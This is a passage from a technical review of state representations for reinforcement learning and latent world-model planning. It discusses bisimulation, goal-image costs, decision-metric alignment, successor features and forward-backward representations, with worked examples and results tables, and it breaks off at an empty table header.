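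This is a practical problem for Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains an encoder to match the full on-policy distance while the agent is still learning to act. Until the agent finds a reward, it has no evidence that any two states differ, so the encoder may merge them too early. The policy then lacks the information it needs to find the reward.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also identify an opposite failure, in which predicted latent states drift outwards and the distances keep growing. They observed it in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, after narrowing the range of angles that earned a reward to 1% of its usual width. DBC failed because its latent states kept growing. With a limit on the length of the latent states, the agent reached the maximum return.

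In a second task, Mountain Car, rewards were already rare, and the state included random numbers as a distraction. Scores stayed near zero for every method without an extra reward for reaching unpredictable states. DBC with that extra reward was unstable, and the agent succeeded only when the length of the latent states was also limited. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss made learning faster and steadier.

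These remedies preserve information while rewards are scarce, but they do not select it by how much it matters to a later reward. The inverse loss, for example, does not train an encoder to keep the robot's flag. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the true reward difference with a predicted one and proves that this prevents zero distances, provided the predictor's errors have some variance. But if all the true rewards are zero, the predicted differences can reflect only those errors. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing information that seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

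### When the background matters

When the task is to reach a position, the representation should ignore the background. Two PointMaze scenes with the ball in the same place lead to equivalent states and earn the same reward whatever the background colour, so a bisimulation that included the reward would merge them too. DINO-Bisim achieves much of this without reward labels, and it handled a background colour gradient that DINO-WM handled poorly even after training on varied backgrounds.

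*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* offers a sounder justification for ignoring what the agent cannot influence. Its algorithm, PPE, learns to identify which sequence of actions brought the agent to its current state. It merges two sequences only if it cannot distinguish where they lead, so its distinctions come from the agent's actions and remain when there is no reward. In a 7 × 7 grid world with five coloured ellipses drifting over the image, PPE stopped merging sequences that led to different agent states after 200,000 episodes per time step. Planning with the learned model then achieved the best possible return. Ignoring the ellipses did no harm because they had no effect on the goal.

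Suppose the robot's flag is part of the background, a coloured panel on the wall that is green when R is clear and red when R is occupied. The panel does not affect how the robot moves, and it stays the same throughout an episode, like the backgrounds in PointMaze. An encoder that ignores the background completely gives the green and red scenes the same latent state, so the robot loses as much return as it did when its encoder dropped the flag.

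In a test like Toso and colleagues', this loss would look like robustness. Changing the panel from green to red would cause 0% degradation in how often the robot reached R, although the robot should have stayed away. Under a policy that always goes to R, the full on-policy distance between the two scenes would be 20, but only if someone supplied the reward during training. As with the lamp, supplying a goal image later would not help, because the encoder would drop the panel from that image too.

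## Stating the objective as a goal image

A goal image can fail even when the encoder has kept everything the user cares about, because the planner uses the image only to compute a distance that nobody designed for the task. The cost $C$ of a plan is the squared distance between its predicted final latent state $\hat{z}_H$ and the goal latent $z_g$. Minimising $C$ is the same as maximising a reward of $-C$ at the end of the plan, with no reward before then.

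### What a goal image can express

Expanding the square shows how much control the user has over this reward:

$$-\|z - z_g\|^2 = 2\,z_g^\top z - \|z\|^2 - \|z_g\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every outcome $z$, and the middle term does not depend on the goal, so a new goal image changes only the first term. Also, $z_g$ has to be a latent state that some image produces.

A goal image describes an end state, so it cannot specify what the agent should avoid on the way. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, examined two released planners whose scores depend only on the final predicted latent state. Suppose a robot can carry a full cup to a shelf either around a laptop or directly over it. If the cup would arrive full either way, both plans get the same score. A spill would affect the score only if it were still visible at the end and the encoder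 kept it.

A single image also gives the user little control over preferences between outcomes. Suppose the cup may go on either of two shelves, but not on the floor between them. Let $A$ and $B$ be the latent states of the two good outcomes and $m$ their midpoint. If the goal latent is equally far from both, then

$$\|m - z_g\|^2 = \|A - z_g\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\|A - B\|^2.$$

The midpoint is always closer to the goal than either shelf is. If the scene with the cup on the floor has a latent state near $m$, the planner will prefer that scene. Taking the smaller of the distances to two goal images would avoid this, but that would be a different cost function.

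Finally, the user cannot mark part of the picture as irrelevant. Suppose a user wants the lamp off and photographs the scene that way, but a mug happens to be in a different place in the photograph. Switching the lamp changes one number in the latent state by 1, and moving the mug changes another by 3. A plan that only switches off the lamp ends at a squared distance of 9 from the goal, while a plan that only moves the mug ends at a squared distance of 1. If the robot has time for only one of these, it moves the mug.

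The usual tests barely examine these limits. On Push-T, the goal image is a later frame from a recorded episode, so it shows an outcome the agent can reach. Both the pusher and the block must match the image for the plan to succeed, although a person who wanted the block moved would rarely care where the pusher ended up. Zhang and Li's version checks only the last step, so nothing that happens earlier can count against a plan.

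### Missing information and a misleading distance

If the planner leaves the lamp on, the encoder may have mapped the scenes with the lamp on and off to the same latent state. It may also have encoded the difference but given it too little weight in the distance, as in the mug example. In that case, a reward head could still tell from the latent state whether the lamp is on.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) name each property in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*. A latent state has information sufficiency if probes can read the relevant quantities from it. It has decision-metric alignment if, for any two plans, the one with the lower latent cost also has the lower real cost. The search keeps the best-ranked plans, so only the order of the costs matters.

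They also derive a condition that guarantees the right order. Let $c_i$ be the real distance between the goal and the state that plan $i$ reaches. Suppose the encoder multiplies every such distance by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and the predicted final latent state is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The planner is then certain to rank plan $i$ ahead of a worse plan $j$ if

$$\mu\, c_j > L\, c_i + 2\varepsilon.$$

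If the encoder merges the goal with a different state, $\mu$ is zero and the condition can never hold. If it keeps all states distinct but stretches some differences three times as much as others, the condition holds only when plan $j$ ends more than three times as far from the goal as plan $i$, even with a perfect predictor. The plans left after a long search tend to end at similar distances from the goal, so the guarantee is weakest for comparing them.

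If the user does not care about the lamp, two scenes that differ only in the lamp are at a real distance of zero. For the plain distance to ignore the lamp completely, the same condition requires their latent distance to be zero too, whatever the factor $L$, so the encoder has to merge them. But it then can't distinguish the two scenes for a later user who does care about the lamp.

### Equal probe scores, unequal planning

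Wang and colleagues tested whether information is enough by training five versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T, for one epoch each. The baseline used the standard loss, and another version left out SIGReg. The inverse-only version added an inverse model. DA-LeWM added the inverse model and a second network, which predicted the current action from the latent states of the present image and one 5, 10 or 15 steps later in the same expert recording. The all-heads version had both networks and two more that predicted stand-ins for reward and value. The researchers discarded all the added networks after training, so every version planned with the same plain distance.

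They fitted linear probes to the frozen latent states and measured $R^2$, the share of variation that a probe explains on held-out data. Separate probes predicted the simulator's state, the action between two latent states, and the action that an expert took towards a goal. To measure alignment, they drew 64 random plans for each of 30 start-goal pairs, executed every plan in the simulator, and computed the rank correlation between latent cost and real distance. This correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

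| Version | State $R^2$ | Action $R^2$ | Goal-action $R^2$ | Rank correlation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| Inverse-only | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| All-heads | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 92.7% |
| Without SIGReg | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 0.03 | 2.0% |

The version without SIGReg lost the information. Its state probe did worse than guessing the average, and the highest latent cost among random plans was only about 1.005 times the lowest, so the planner had almost no basis for choosing among them. Across the other four versions, probe scores differ by no more than 0.03, while success rates range from 49.3% to 92.7%. Something other than the information these probes measure must explain the difference in success.

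The results do not show whether the latent states kept the reward. Wang and colleagues state that reward and value probes also changed little between versions, but they give no scores. They meant the reward stand-in to measure the block's distance from its goal pose, but the code read the wrong coordinates. They therefore caution against using the all-heads result to judge whether training on reward helps. The state probe is better evidence, because the Push-T objective depends only on the simulator's state. But its single score of 0.90 covers seven coordinates, so the encoder could still represent one of them poorly, such as the block's angle.

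The action networks did change the latent geometry. The correlation between the size of an action and how far the latent state moved was −0.03 in the baseline, 0.38 with the inverse network and 0.43 in DA-LeWM. An inverse network does not strictly require this correlation, since it could recover the action from the direction of the movement alone.

Better ranking explains only part of the improvement in planning. DA-LeWM's success rate was 29 points higher than the inverse-only version's, although its rank correlation was no higher. The real distance used in this measurement may partly explain this, because it adds errors in position and angle without rescaling them. The success test allows a position error of 20 units or an angle error of about 0.35 radians, but the distance counts 0.35 radians the same as 0.35 units of position, so it almost ignores the block's orientation. Among the 30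 best plans at the end of a search, the rank correlation was close to zero for all four versions that kept the information.

The gap in success also shrinks with training. After ten epochs, DA-LeWM reached 98.7% on Push-T, against a published 96% for LeWorldModel. Its lead was 1.3 points with the two-joint arm, 6.7 when moving a cube and 9 in two-room navigation. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the one-epoch gap may be luck. The experiment is good evidence that models with similar probe scores can differ greatly in how well they plan, but weaker evidence that the difference stays large once they are fully trained.

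### Can the action be recovered?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, look for a measurement that predicts planning success without running the planner. They train two small networks to recover the action from a latent state, the next latent state and the difference between them. They train one on real transitions, where the next latent state is encoded from the real next image, and the other on predicted transitions, where it comes from the predictor. They then test each network on both kinds of transition, and the four errors make up the Action-Consistency Transfer Matrix, or ATM.

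On the cube task, models with a lower recovery error on real transitions usually planned better, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary prediction loss. Adding a penalty for poor transfer from real to predicted transitions, with its weight fitted to the same models, raised the first correlation only to 0.82.

Chen and colleagues then added an inverse loss to LeWorldModel in two places. Applied to real transitions, the loss cut the recovery error from 0.37 to 0.16 and raised success on the cube task from 74% to 84%. Applied to predicted transitions, it cut their error from 0.37 to 0.11, but the error for real transitions fell only to 0.34 and success rose to 78%. The predictor receives the action as an input, so it can copy the action into its output in a form that does not appear in real latent states. This fits Strohm and colleagues' finding that an inverse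 loss helps mainly by training the encoder.

The measurement takes a few seconds per model once the latent states are stored, while running the planner takes minutes or hours. On the cube task, it correctly ranked 83% of model pairs by success rate, and 99% of the pairs whose rates differed by more than five points. It was less informative in two-room navigation, where the recovery error on real transitions stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 while success ranged from 87% to 94%.

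A low recovery error shows that information about actions can be decoded from the latent state, but not that the right outcome is nearest to the goal latent. Like the inverse objective, it also doesn't guarantee that the encoder has kept the robot's flag.

### Executing the plans that the planner considered

Zhang and Li measured the distance inside working planners. They took the released DINO-WM and a related model, JEPA-WM, which shares its frozen DINOv2 encoder but has a different predictor. For each of 144 episodes per task, they executed 64 candidate plans from the same starting state. The true cost $J$ of a plan was its final distance from the goal, as defined by the task's success test, divided by the largest distance that counts as success. They then calculated a normalised regret,

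$$\frac{\sum_i \big(J_i(\hat{c}_i) - J_i^*\big)}{\sum_i \big(\bar{J}_i - J_i^*\big)},$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the plan with the lowest latent cost in episode $i$, $J_i^*$ is the lowest true cost among the candidates, and $\bar{J}_i$ is their average. The regret is 0 if the latent cost always picks out the best plan and 1 if it does no better than a random choice.

Errors in the predictor could also cause a bad choice. To rule these out, Zhang and Li encoded the image that each plan actually led to and measured the distance from this latent to the goal latent. As a second check, they measured its distance to the goal of a different episode. These are the results for JEPA-WM on the last round of a small search that tries 320 plans.

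| Task | Predicted outcome | Real outcome | Real outcome, wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Two rooms joined by a door | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Robot arm reaching past a wall | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

In PointMaze, the predictor causes nearly all the regret, and the distance between latent states works well when the actual outcome is known. On Push-T, knowing the outcome barely helps, so the regret comes mainly from the latent states or the distance between them. This check does not show whether DINOv2 lost the relevant detail or the distance gave it too little weight. For the robot arm, the right goal image is hardly better than a wrong one, so the image does little to specify the objective.

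Much of this doesn't show up in success rates. Zhang and Li compared the small search with the released setting, which tries 9,000 plans. For JEPA-WM, they also executed every plan in the final round.

| Task and search | Some final plan succeeds | Top-ranked plan | Random final plan | With replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% | 89.6% |
| PointMaze, released | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 91.0% |
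| Push-T, small | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Push-T, released | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 68.1% |

With replanning, both searches reach about 90% success on PointMaze. But after the small search, the top-ranked plan fails in more than a third of the episodes where a successful plan was available. After the large search, the top-ranked plan does no better than one drawn at random from the final round.

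The distance is still good enough to lead the search towards plausible plans, but it can barely tell the last few apart. On Push-T, the same distance guided both searches, and a random plan from the final round succeeds 1.8% of the time after the small search and 66.7% after the large one.

### Repairs that leave the encoder frozen

If the latent state holds the right information but the distance reflects it poorly, changing the distance may be enough. SIGReg spreads LeWorldModel's latent states even along directions that carry no useful signal, and the plain distance counts all directions equally. Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, therefore measure distance along only some directions of the latent space.

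Their method looks for directions whose future is predictable. Suppose the latent state's coordinate along one direction changes according to $z' = \lambda z + \text{noise}$. SIGReg keeps the variance of both $z$ and $z'$ close to 1, so the variance of the noise must be $1 - \lambda^2$. This is 0.02 if $\lambda$ is 0.99 and 0.99 if $\lambda$ is 0.1. For the whole latent state, a matrix $A$ takes the place of $\lambda$, and the noise has covariance $I - AA^\top$. Jang and Ryoo fit $A$ to recorded latent states, find the $k$ directions with the least noise, and use them as the columns of a matrix $U_k$. The new cost is

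$$\|U_k^\top \hat{z}_H - U_k^\top z_g\|.$$

They also restrict $A$ so that the same directions are the most predictable at every planning horizon. They choose $k$ by comparing planning success for several values on a separate set of trials.

The gains were large in navigation. When the planner looked ten predictor steps ahead instead of the usual five, success rose from 60% to 96.7% in two-room navigation and from 42% to 96.7% in a U-shaped maze. Keeping random directions instead did not give a comparable improvement. Push-T needed all 192 directions. The method did no better than keeping random directions on the two-joint arm and the cube task.

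Jang and Ryoo aim to keep the directions relevant to planning, but they judge relevance by predictability and fit the projection without using actions. Like Rakelly and colleagues' state-only objective, the projection can therefore lose whether a gripper is open or closed when a single action controls it, even if the encoder has kept that information. It tends to keep a lamp that never changes during an episode, whether or not the user cares about it. It also uses the same directions for every goal image.

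*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) learns the cost from experience instead. It uses a frozen I-JEPA image encoder in a task where a ball must pass through a doorway to reach the next room. When the ball is just across the wall from the goal, the image nearly matches the goal image, but the ball still has a long way to travel. The plain distance can therefore be lower if the ball stays there than if it moves towards the door.

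They add a small network, the adapter $A_\theta$, which transforms both the predicted latent state and the goal latent before the planner compares them. Training starts with the ball near each goal, where the plain distance works fairly well. If an attempt succeeds, later observations should usually be closer to the goal than earlier ones, so the adapter learns to give them a lower cost. For an earlier observation $e$ and a later one $l$, the loss is

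$$\max\big(0,\; m + c_\theta(l) - c_\theta(e)\big),$$

where $c_\theta$ is the adapted cost and $m$ is a required margin. Failed attempts supply some further comparisons, based on how near they came to successful routes. The researchers then move the starting positions farther away and repeat the process.

On goals the adapter had not trained on, success rose from 27 to 49 out of 50 trials in the two rooms and from 41 to 48 in a maze. When the wall blocked the direct route, success rose from 4 to 22 out of 23. The adapter also improved the ranking of positions after the wall and door had moved. But training it for the two rooms took 6,121 attempts, each with a signal for whether the ball had reached the goal. That signal is a simple reward, so the method loses part of the appeal of reward-free planning.

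A learned cost can also favour the wrong outcome. Zhang and Li trained one for PointMaze to predict how many frames separate two recorded observations. On fixed sets of plans, it roughly halved the regret when the true cost included the ball's velocity. In the planner, success fell from 33 of 48 episodes to 28 when the learned cost was used to choose among the final plans, and to 21 when it was used throughout the search. The success test checked only position, and in most of the episodes where the learned cost led to a worse choice than the original planner's, the chosen plan ended closer to the goal when velocity was counted but no closer in position.

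Neither the projection nor the adapter can separate two states that the encoder has merged. The two states have the same latent state $z$, so they also have the same $U_k^\top z$ and $A_\theta(z)$ and are equally far from any goal. A projection can never increase the distance between two latent states. An adapter can enlarge a small difference, but it also enlarges prediction errors, as a steep reward head does. Jang and Ryoo acknowledge that changing the cost cannot make up for information missing from the representation.

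Suppose Mylonas and Spyropoulos's success signal required the lamp to be off, but the encoder did not encode the lamp. Observations from just before and just after the agent switched the lamp off would have the same latent state, and therefore the same cost. The loss for that pair would be exactly $m$ whatever the adapter's weights, and additional successful attempts would only add more such pairs.

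## Stating the objective as a weighted sum of learned features

Even with a better distance, a goal image describes only an end state. A reward can state a task more flexibly, because it can score every step and can be negative. An agent can prepare for rewards it has not seen by learning state features and many policies, each of which maximises a different weighted sum of those features. When the agent is given a reward, it finds the weights that fit the reward best and runs the policy for those weights. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent does not search for a plan.

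### From a reward to a policy

Let $\phi(s)$ be a vector of $d$ features of state $s$, which could simply be its latent state. Suppose that the reward for a step depends only on the state it leads to. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the expected discounted sums of the features it will encounter:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Big].$$

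If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=\phi(s)^\top w$, the value of an action is the same weighted sum of the successor features:

$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

In the two-cell example, suppose a feature is 1 in cell R and 0 in cell L. If a robot always goes to R and the discount is 0.9, its successor feature is 10. Multiplying this by the user's reward for each step in R gives the policy's value without any new learning, so the policy is worth 30 if the reward is 3 and −20 if it is −2.

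This evaluates one policy. To act well, the agent needs different policies for different weights, so it learns a network $\psi(s,a,w)$ for a whole family of them:

$$\pi_w(s) = \arg\max_a \psi(s,a,w)^\top w.$$

Training draws $w$ at random and uses recorded steps, which don't have to include rewards. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, it moves $\psi(s,a,w)$ towards $\phi(s') + \gamma\,\psi(s',\pi_w(s'),w)$.

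The user then supplies the reward for a sample of recorded states, and the agent fits it by linear regression:

$$w_r = \arg\min_w \mathbb{E}\big[(r(s)-\phi(s)^\top w)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s)\,r(s)\big].$$

The averages are over the recorded states. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) explain in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that the policy $\pi_{w_r}$ is optimal if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features and the agent has learned $\psi$ exactly.

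The goal-image cost is a weighted sum of this kind too, if the squared length of the latent state counts as a feature. A user who can choose the weights freely can also penalise carrying a full cup over a laptop, provided that some feature encodes the cup's position along the way.

### The part of the reward that is lost

Most rewards are not exact weighted sums of the features. Let $\hat r(s)=\phi(s)^\top w_r$ be the fitted reward and $\varepsilon$ the largest difference between $r$ and $\hat r$ in any state. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal for $r$ and $\hat\pi$ for $\hat r$. As with the midpoint rewards for merged states, the error changes the value of each policy by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so

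$$
Q_r^{\pi^*}-Q_r^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.
$$

Suppose there are three equally common states. One feature marks the first two and another marks the third, and the reward is $(1,-1,2)$. The regression gives

$$
\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&0\\0&1/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi r]=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_r=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}.
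$$

The fitted reward is $(0,0,2)$, which gives the first two states the same reward. This does no harm if the agent can reach the third state and stay there. But if the agent starts where it can reach only the first two, every policy has a fitted value of zero, and the agent may settle in the second state. With a discount of 0.9, it then earns −10 when it could have earned 10. This loss of 20 equals the bound for $\varepsilon=1$.

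These features merge the first two states, so no function of them can recover the reward, and the $D/2$ bound for merged states applies. A weighted sum can also fail when the features distinguish every state. In the robot example, let $f$ be 1 if R is clear and −1 if it is occupied, and let $p$ be 1 if the robot is in R and −1 if it is in L. Suppose the recordings contain all four combinations equally often. The table compares the reward with the best fits from two sets of features.

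| State | Reward | Fit from a constant, $f$ and $p$ | Fit from $p$ and $f \times p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In L, R clear | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| In R, R clear | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In L, R occupied | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| In R, R occupied | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first set records both the flag and the position, so a nonlinear reward head could compute the reward exactly. But the linear fit does not depend on the robot's position, so it favours neither cell. The second set leads to perfect behaviour because its fitted reward favours R when R is clear and L when R is occupied.

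Both fits are off by 0.5 in every state, so the bound is 10 for both. With the first, a robot that happens to prefer R loses the full 10 in an occupied episode. With the second, it loses nothing, because the error depends only on the flag, which no action can change. The size of the unexpressed reward is therefore a poor predictor of how much the agent loses, unless we also know how much its actions affect that reward.

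Expressing every reward on $n$ states as a weighted sum takes $n$ linearly independent features. Keeping only the information needed to determine every reward is much easier, because an encoder can do it by giving each state a different number.

### Which features suit unknown rewards

In their 2023 tests, Touati and colleagues tried features from ten kinds of training, including latent prediction and an inverse model. The results varied a lot with the choice of features, and nobody had a theory of which ones should work best. Ollivier (2025) supplies one in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*

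A theory of this kind needs some assumption about the rewards to come. Ollivier considers three families of random rewards. The first gives a reward for reaching a randomly chosen state, the second gives every state an independent Gaussian reward, and the third scatters a few rewards of random sign and size. The same features are best on average for all three.

The result also assumes that a strong penalty, with weight $T$, keeps the agent close to a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as the one that collected the recordings. The features are optimal up to an error that shrinks like $1/T^2$. It is unclear how well they would work for an agent that behaves very differently from the recordings.

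The criterion uses the advantage of an action, which is how much its value exceeds the average value of the actions that $\pi_0$ would take in the same state. The best features are the reward functions whose advantages are largest relative to the size of the reward, because the choice of action matters most for them. If the robot's flag occasionally changes at random, a reward that depends only on the flag has an advantage of zero, because no action affects it. A reward that depends on $f \times p$ has a positive advantage when the robot makes the right move. The criterion therefore favours the kind of feature that worked in the table.

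In deterministic environments with a discount close to 1, the best features are the leading eigenfunctions of

$$\Delta^{-1}+(\Delta^{-1})^*, \qquad \Delta^{-1} = \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t P_{\pi_0}^t,$$

where $P_{\pi_0}$ gives the transition probabilities under $\pi_0$ and the star reverses the direction of time. These features describe where rewards lie on a large scale. With a discount close to 0, the best features instead describe short-range detail. A set of features that suits a patient agent may therefore be wrong for an impatient one, even in the same environment and for the same rewards.

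Ollivier also proves that the Bellman gap, a natural measure of success, cannot help choose features. The gap is the amount by which estimated values fail to satisfy the equation linking each state's value to the next state's. Averaged over the random rewards, its size depends only on how many independent features there are, not on which ones.

The paper gives no algorithm for learning the best features. Its reward families also do not distinguish a user's likely wishes from arbitrary patterns of numbers. If the user cares about a lamp whose switch contributes little to the average advantage, the best features for random rewards may leave out the lamp.

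### Forward-backward representations

Successor features need some separate way of choosing $\phi$. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid this by modelling which states the agent will visit. For a policy $\pi$, the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in $s$. The value of any reward follows from it:

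$$Q_r^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s').$$

A forward-backward (FB) representation approximates the successor measure with two networks, each of which outputs $d$ numbers:

$$M^{\pi_w}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,w)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the recordings. $F$ describes the future of a state and action under policy $\pi_w$, and $B$ describes how the agent can reach a state. A large product of $F$ and $B$ means that $\pi_w$ will visit $s'$ more often than $s'$ occurs in the recordings.

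The agent converts a reward $r$ into a vector by averaging $r(s)B(s)$ over states drawn from $\rho$, which gives $w_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[r(s)B(s)]$. To reach one known state $g$, it can use $B(g)$ as the vector, and it can subtract a multiple of $B(s)$ for each state $s$ that it should avoid. In state $s$, the policy $\pi_w$ chooses the action $a$ with the highest $F(s,a,w)^\top w$.

The proof that this works for every reward is short. If the approximation is exact, putting it into the formula for $Q$ gives

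$$Q_r^{\pi_{w_r}}(s,a) = F(s,a,w_r)^\top \sum_{s'} B(s')\,\rho(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,w_r)^\top w_r.$$

So in every state, $\pi_{w_r}$ takes the action whose true value under $\pi_{w_r}$ is highest, and any policy with that property is optimal. The argument holds for any bounded reward. In the 2021 version, $B$ also takes the action as an input, so the guarantee, unlike Rakelly and colleagues' forward objective, covers the button that gives a reward only when the light is on.

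Training draws a random $w$, a recorded step from $s$ to $s_1$, and an unrelated recorded state $s'$. It moves the predicted visits from $s$ to $s'$ towards $\gamma$ times the predicted visits from $s_1$ to $s'$, and it raises the predicted visits from $s$ to $s_1$, which the agent reached. Touati and colleagues point out that setting $F$ and $B$ to zero does not solve this problem, whereas setting $\phi$ and $\psi$ to zero solves the equation for successor features.

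The training also favours keeping the robot's flag, unlike latent prediction alone. In an episode where R is clear, the robot never visits a state in which R is occupied, so the correct prediction for such a state is zero. If $B$ merged the flag's two values, the prediction would be the same for both and wrong for at least one.

### What a finite dimension costs

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that when $B$ depends on both state and action, an exact representation needs a dimension $d$ at least as large as the number of state-action pairs. A grid world with 104 states and four actions needs at least 416 dimensions, and a continuous environment needs infinitely many.

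With a smaller $d$, FB has the same kind of blind spot as successor features. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), FB trains $F(s,a,w)^\top w$ as the value of the reward

$$R_w(s) = B(s)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]^{-1}\,w.$$

Substituting $w_r=\mathbb{E}[rB]$ gives exactly the least-squares fit of the reward to the features in $B$. If $B$ consists of the two features in the three-state example, the reward $(1,-1,0)$ becomes the zero vector, so every action has an estimated value of zero. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that FB treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero.

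The loss is systematic. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024) explain in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* that FB concentrates on the main eigenvectors of the dynamics, which blurs a reward over nearby states. The agent can locate the reward roughly but may miss its exact position.

Touati and Ollivier do give a guarantee for imperfect training. If $F^\top B$ differs from the correct ratio $M^{\pi}/\rho$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, the policy loses at most

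$$\frac{3\varepsilon\max|r|}{1-\gamma}.$$

With rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, this bound is $30\varepsilon$. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 therefore requires an average error below 1/30, which is about a third of a percent of the correct ratio's average of 10 over the recordings. Zheng and colleagues show that when $d$ is low, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal values. Keeping rewards within a fixed range limits how much value a policy can lose, so their more important finding is that no amount of training removes the error.

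A designer can use the available dimensions better by telling the agent what rewards may depend on. If the designer knows that every reward will depend only on the robot's position, $B$ can take just the position as input while $F$ still takes the full state. With perfect training, the agent can then handle any reward that is a function of position, including nonlinear functions, but it cannot express a reward that depends on the flag.

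A second difficulty is that $F$ defines the policies that determine what it should predict. Zheng and colleagues find that the standard convergence proof does not apply to this circular problem. Their alternative, one-step FB, models only the visits of the policy that made the recordings, then chooses the action that would be best if the agent followed that policy afterwards. In small test problems, its errors were 100,000 times smaller than FB's, and across ten control domains its average performance was 24% higher.

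One step of improvement does not generally produce an optimal policy, even with perfect training. For instance, if the recordings come from random wandering, the agent judges each action by the reward that random wandering would earn afterwards. The gain over FB therefore suggests that, in these domains, unreliable training hurt FB more than its stronger theoretical guarantee helped.

### Where the errors appear

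Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, compare these methods by splitting the lost value into three parts:

$$\text{lost value} \le C_1\,\varepsilon_{\text{inference}} + C_2\,\varepsilon_{\text{reward}} + C_3\,\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}.$$

The reward error is the part of the reward that the features cannot express. For successor features, its constant $C_2$ is $2/(1-\gamma)$, as in the bound above. The approximation error comes from learning the networks imperfectly. The inference error arises when the procedure for turning a reward into a policy is inexact.

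An older form of successor features stores a fixed set of policies and, in each state, takes the action with the highest value under any of them. It has an inference error because the set may not contain a good policy for the new reward. Indexing the policies by their weights removes this error but makes the network harder to train. FB has no separate reward error in this breakdown, and its inference error measures how far the product $F^\top B$ is from the true successor measure.

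Di Ventura and colleagues computed all three errors in the grid world with 104 states. For successor features, the reward error fell to zero as $d$ grew. For FB, the inference error was the largest part of the total. It also fell as $d$ grew, but the approximation error rose. The total error was similar for all the methods.

FB has no separate reward error partly because of how the errors are classified. With finite $d$, the agent still acts on a fitted reward, and whatever the fit leaves out is counted as inference error. Touati and colleagues make much the same point when they say that both methods are exactly optimal only for a $d$-dimensional family of rewards. FB has the practical advantage of learning its features from the successor measure, so nobody has to choose a separate training signal for them.

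### Latent prediction without a planner

*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) connects these methods to the JEPA world models of the earlier sections. It predicts a policy's successor features instead of the next latent state, so it can choose actions without a search.

It trains two encoders. The state encoder $E$ supplies the input for predictions and policies, while the task encoder $\phi$ supplies the features to which the agent will later fit rewards. A robot might need precise joint angles to move, for example, but only its location in a building to express its tasks. The predictor $T$ and the encoder $E$ minimise

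$$\big\|T(E(s),a,w) - \phi(s') - \gamma\,T(E(s'),a',w)\big\|^2,$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi_w$ takes in $s'$. Each update treats the last two terms as fixed targets. A second predictor trains $\phi$ in the same way with the roles of the encoders swapped, and a further penalty keeps the numbers in each encoding spread out and uncorrelated.

Bagatella and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version with linear predictors, the encoders do not collapse if they start out well spread and the predictors learn much faster than the encoders. They also relate this training to learning a successor measure, which FB also learns. The main version of that result assumes that, under every policy, moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back. Many ordinary events violate this assumption. For example, a cup spills much more easily than it refills.

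They tested TD-JEPA on four simulated locomotion and navigation domains, scored by return out of 1,000, and on nine domains of mazes and object manipulation, scored by success at reaching a goal. The table includes two baselines that learn features by latent prediction. BYOL predicts one step ahead, and BYOL-γ predicts many steps ahead, but only for the recorded behaviour.

| Test and input | BYOL | BYOL-γ | FB | TD-JEPA |
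|---|---|---|---|---|
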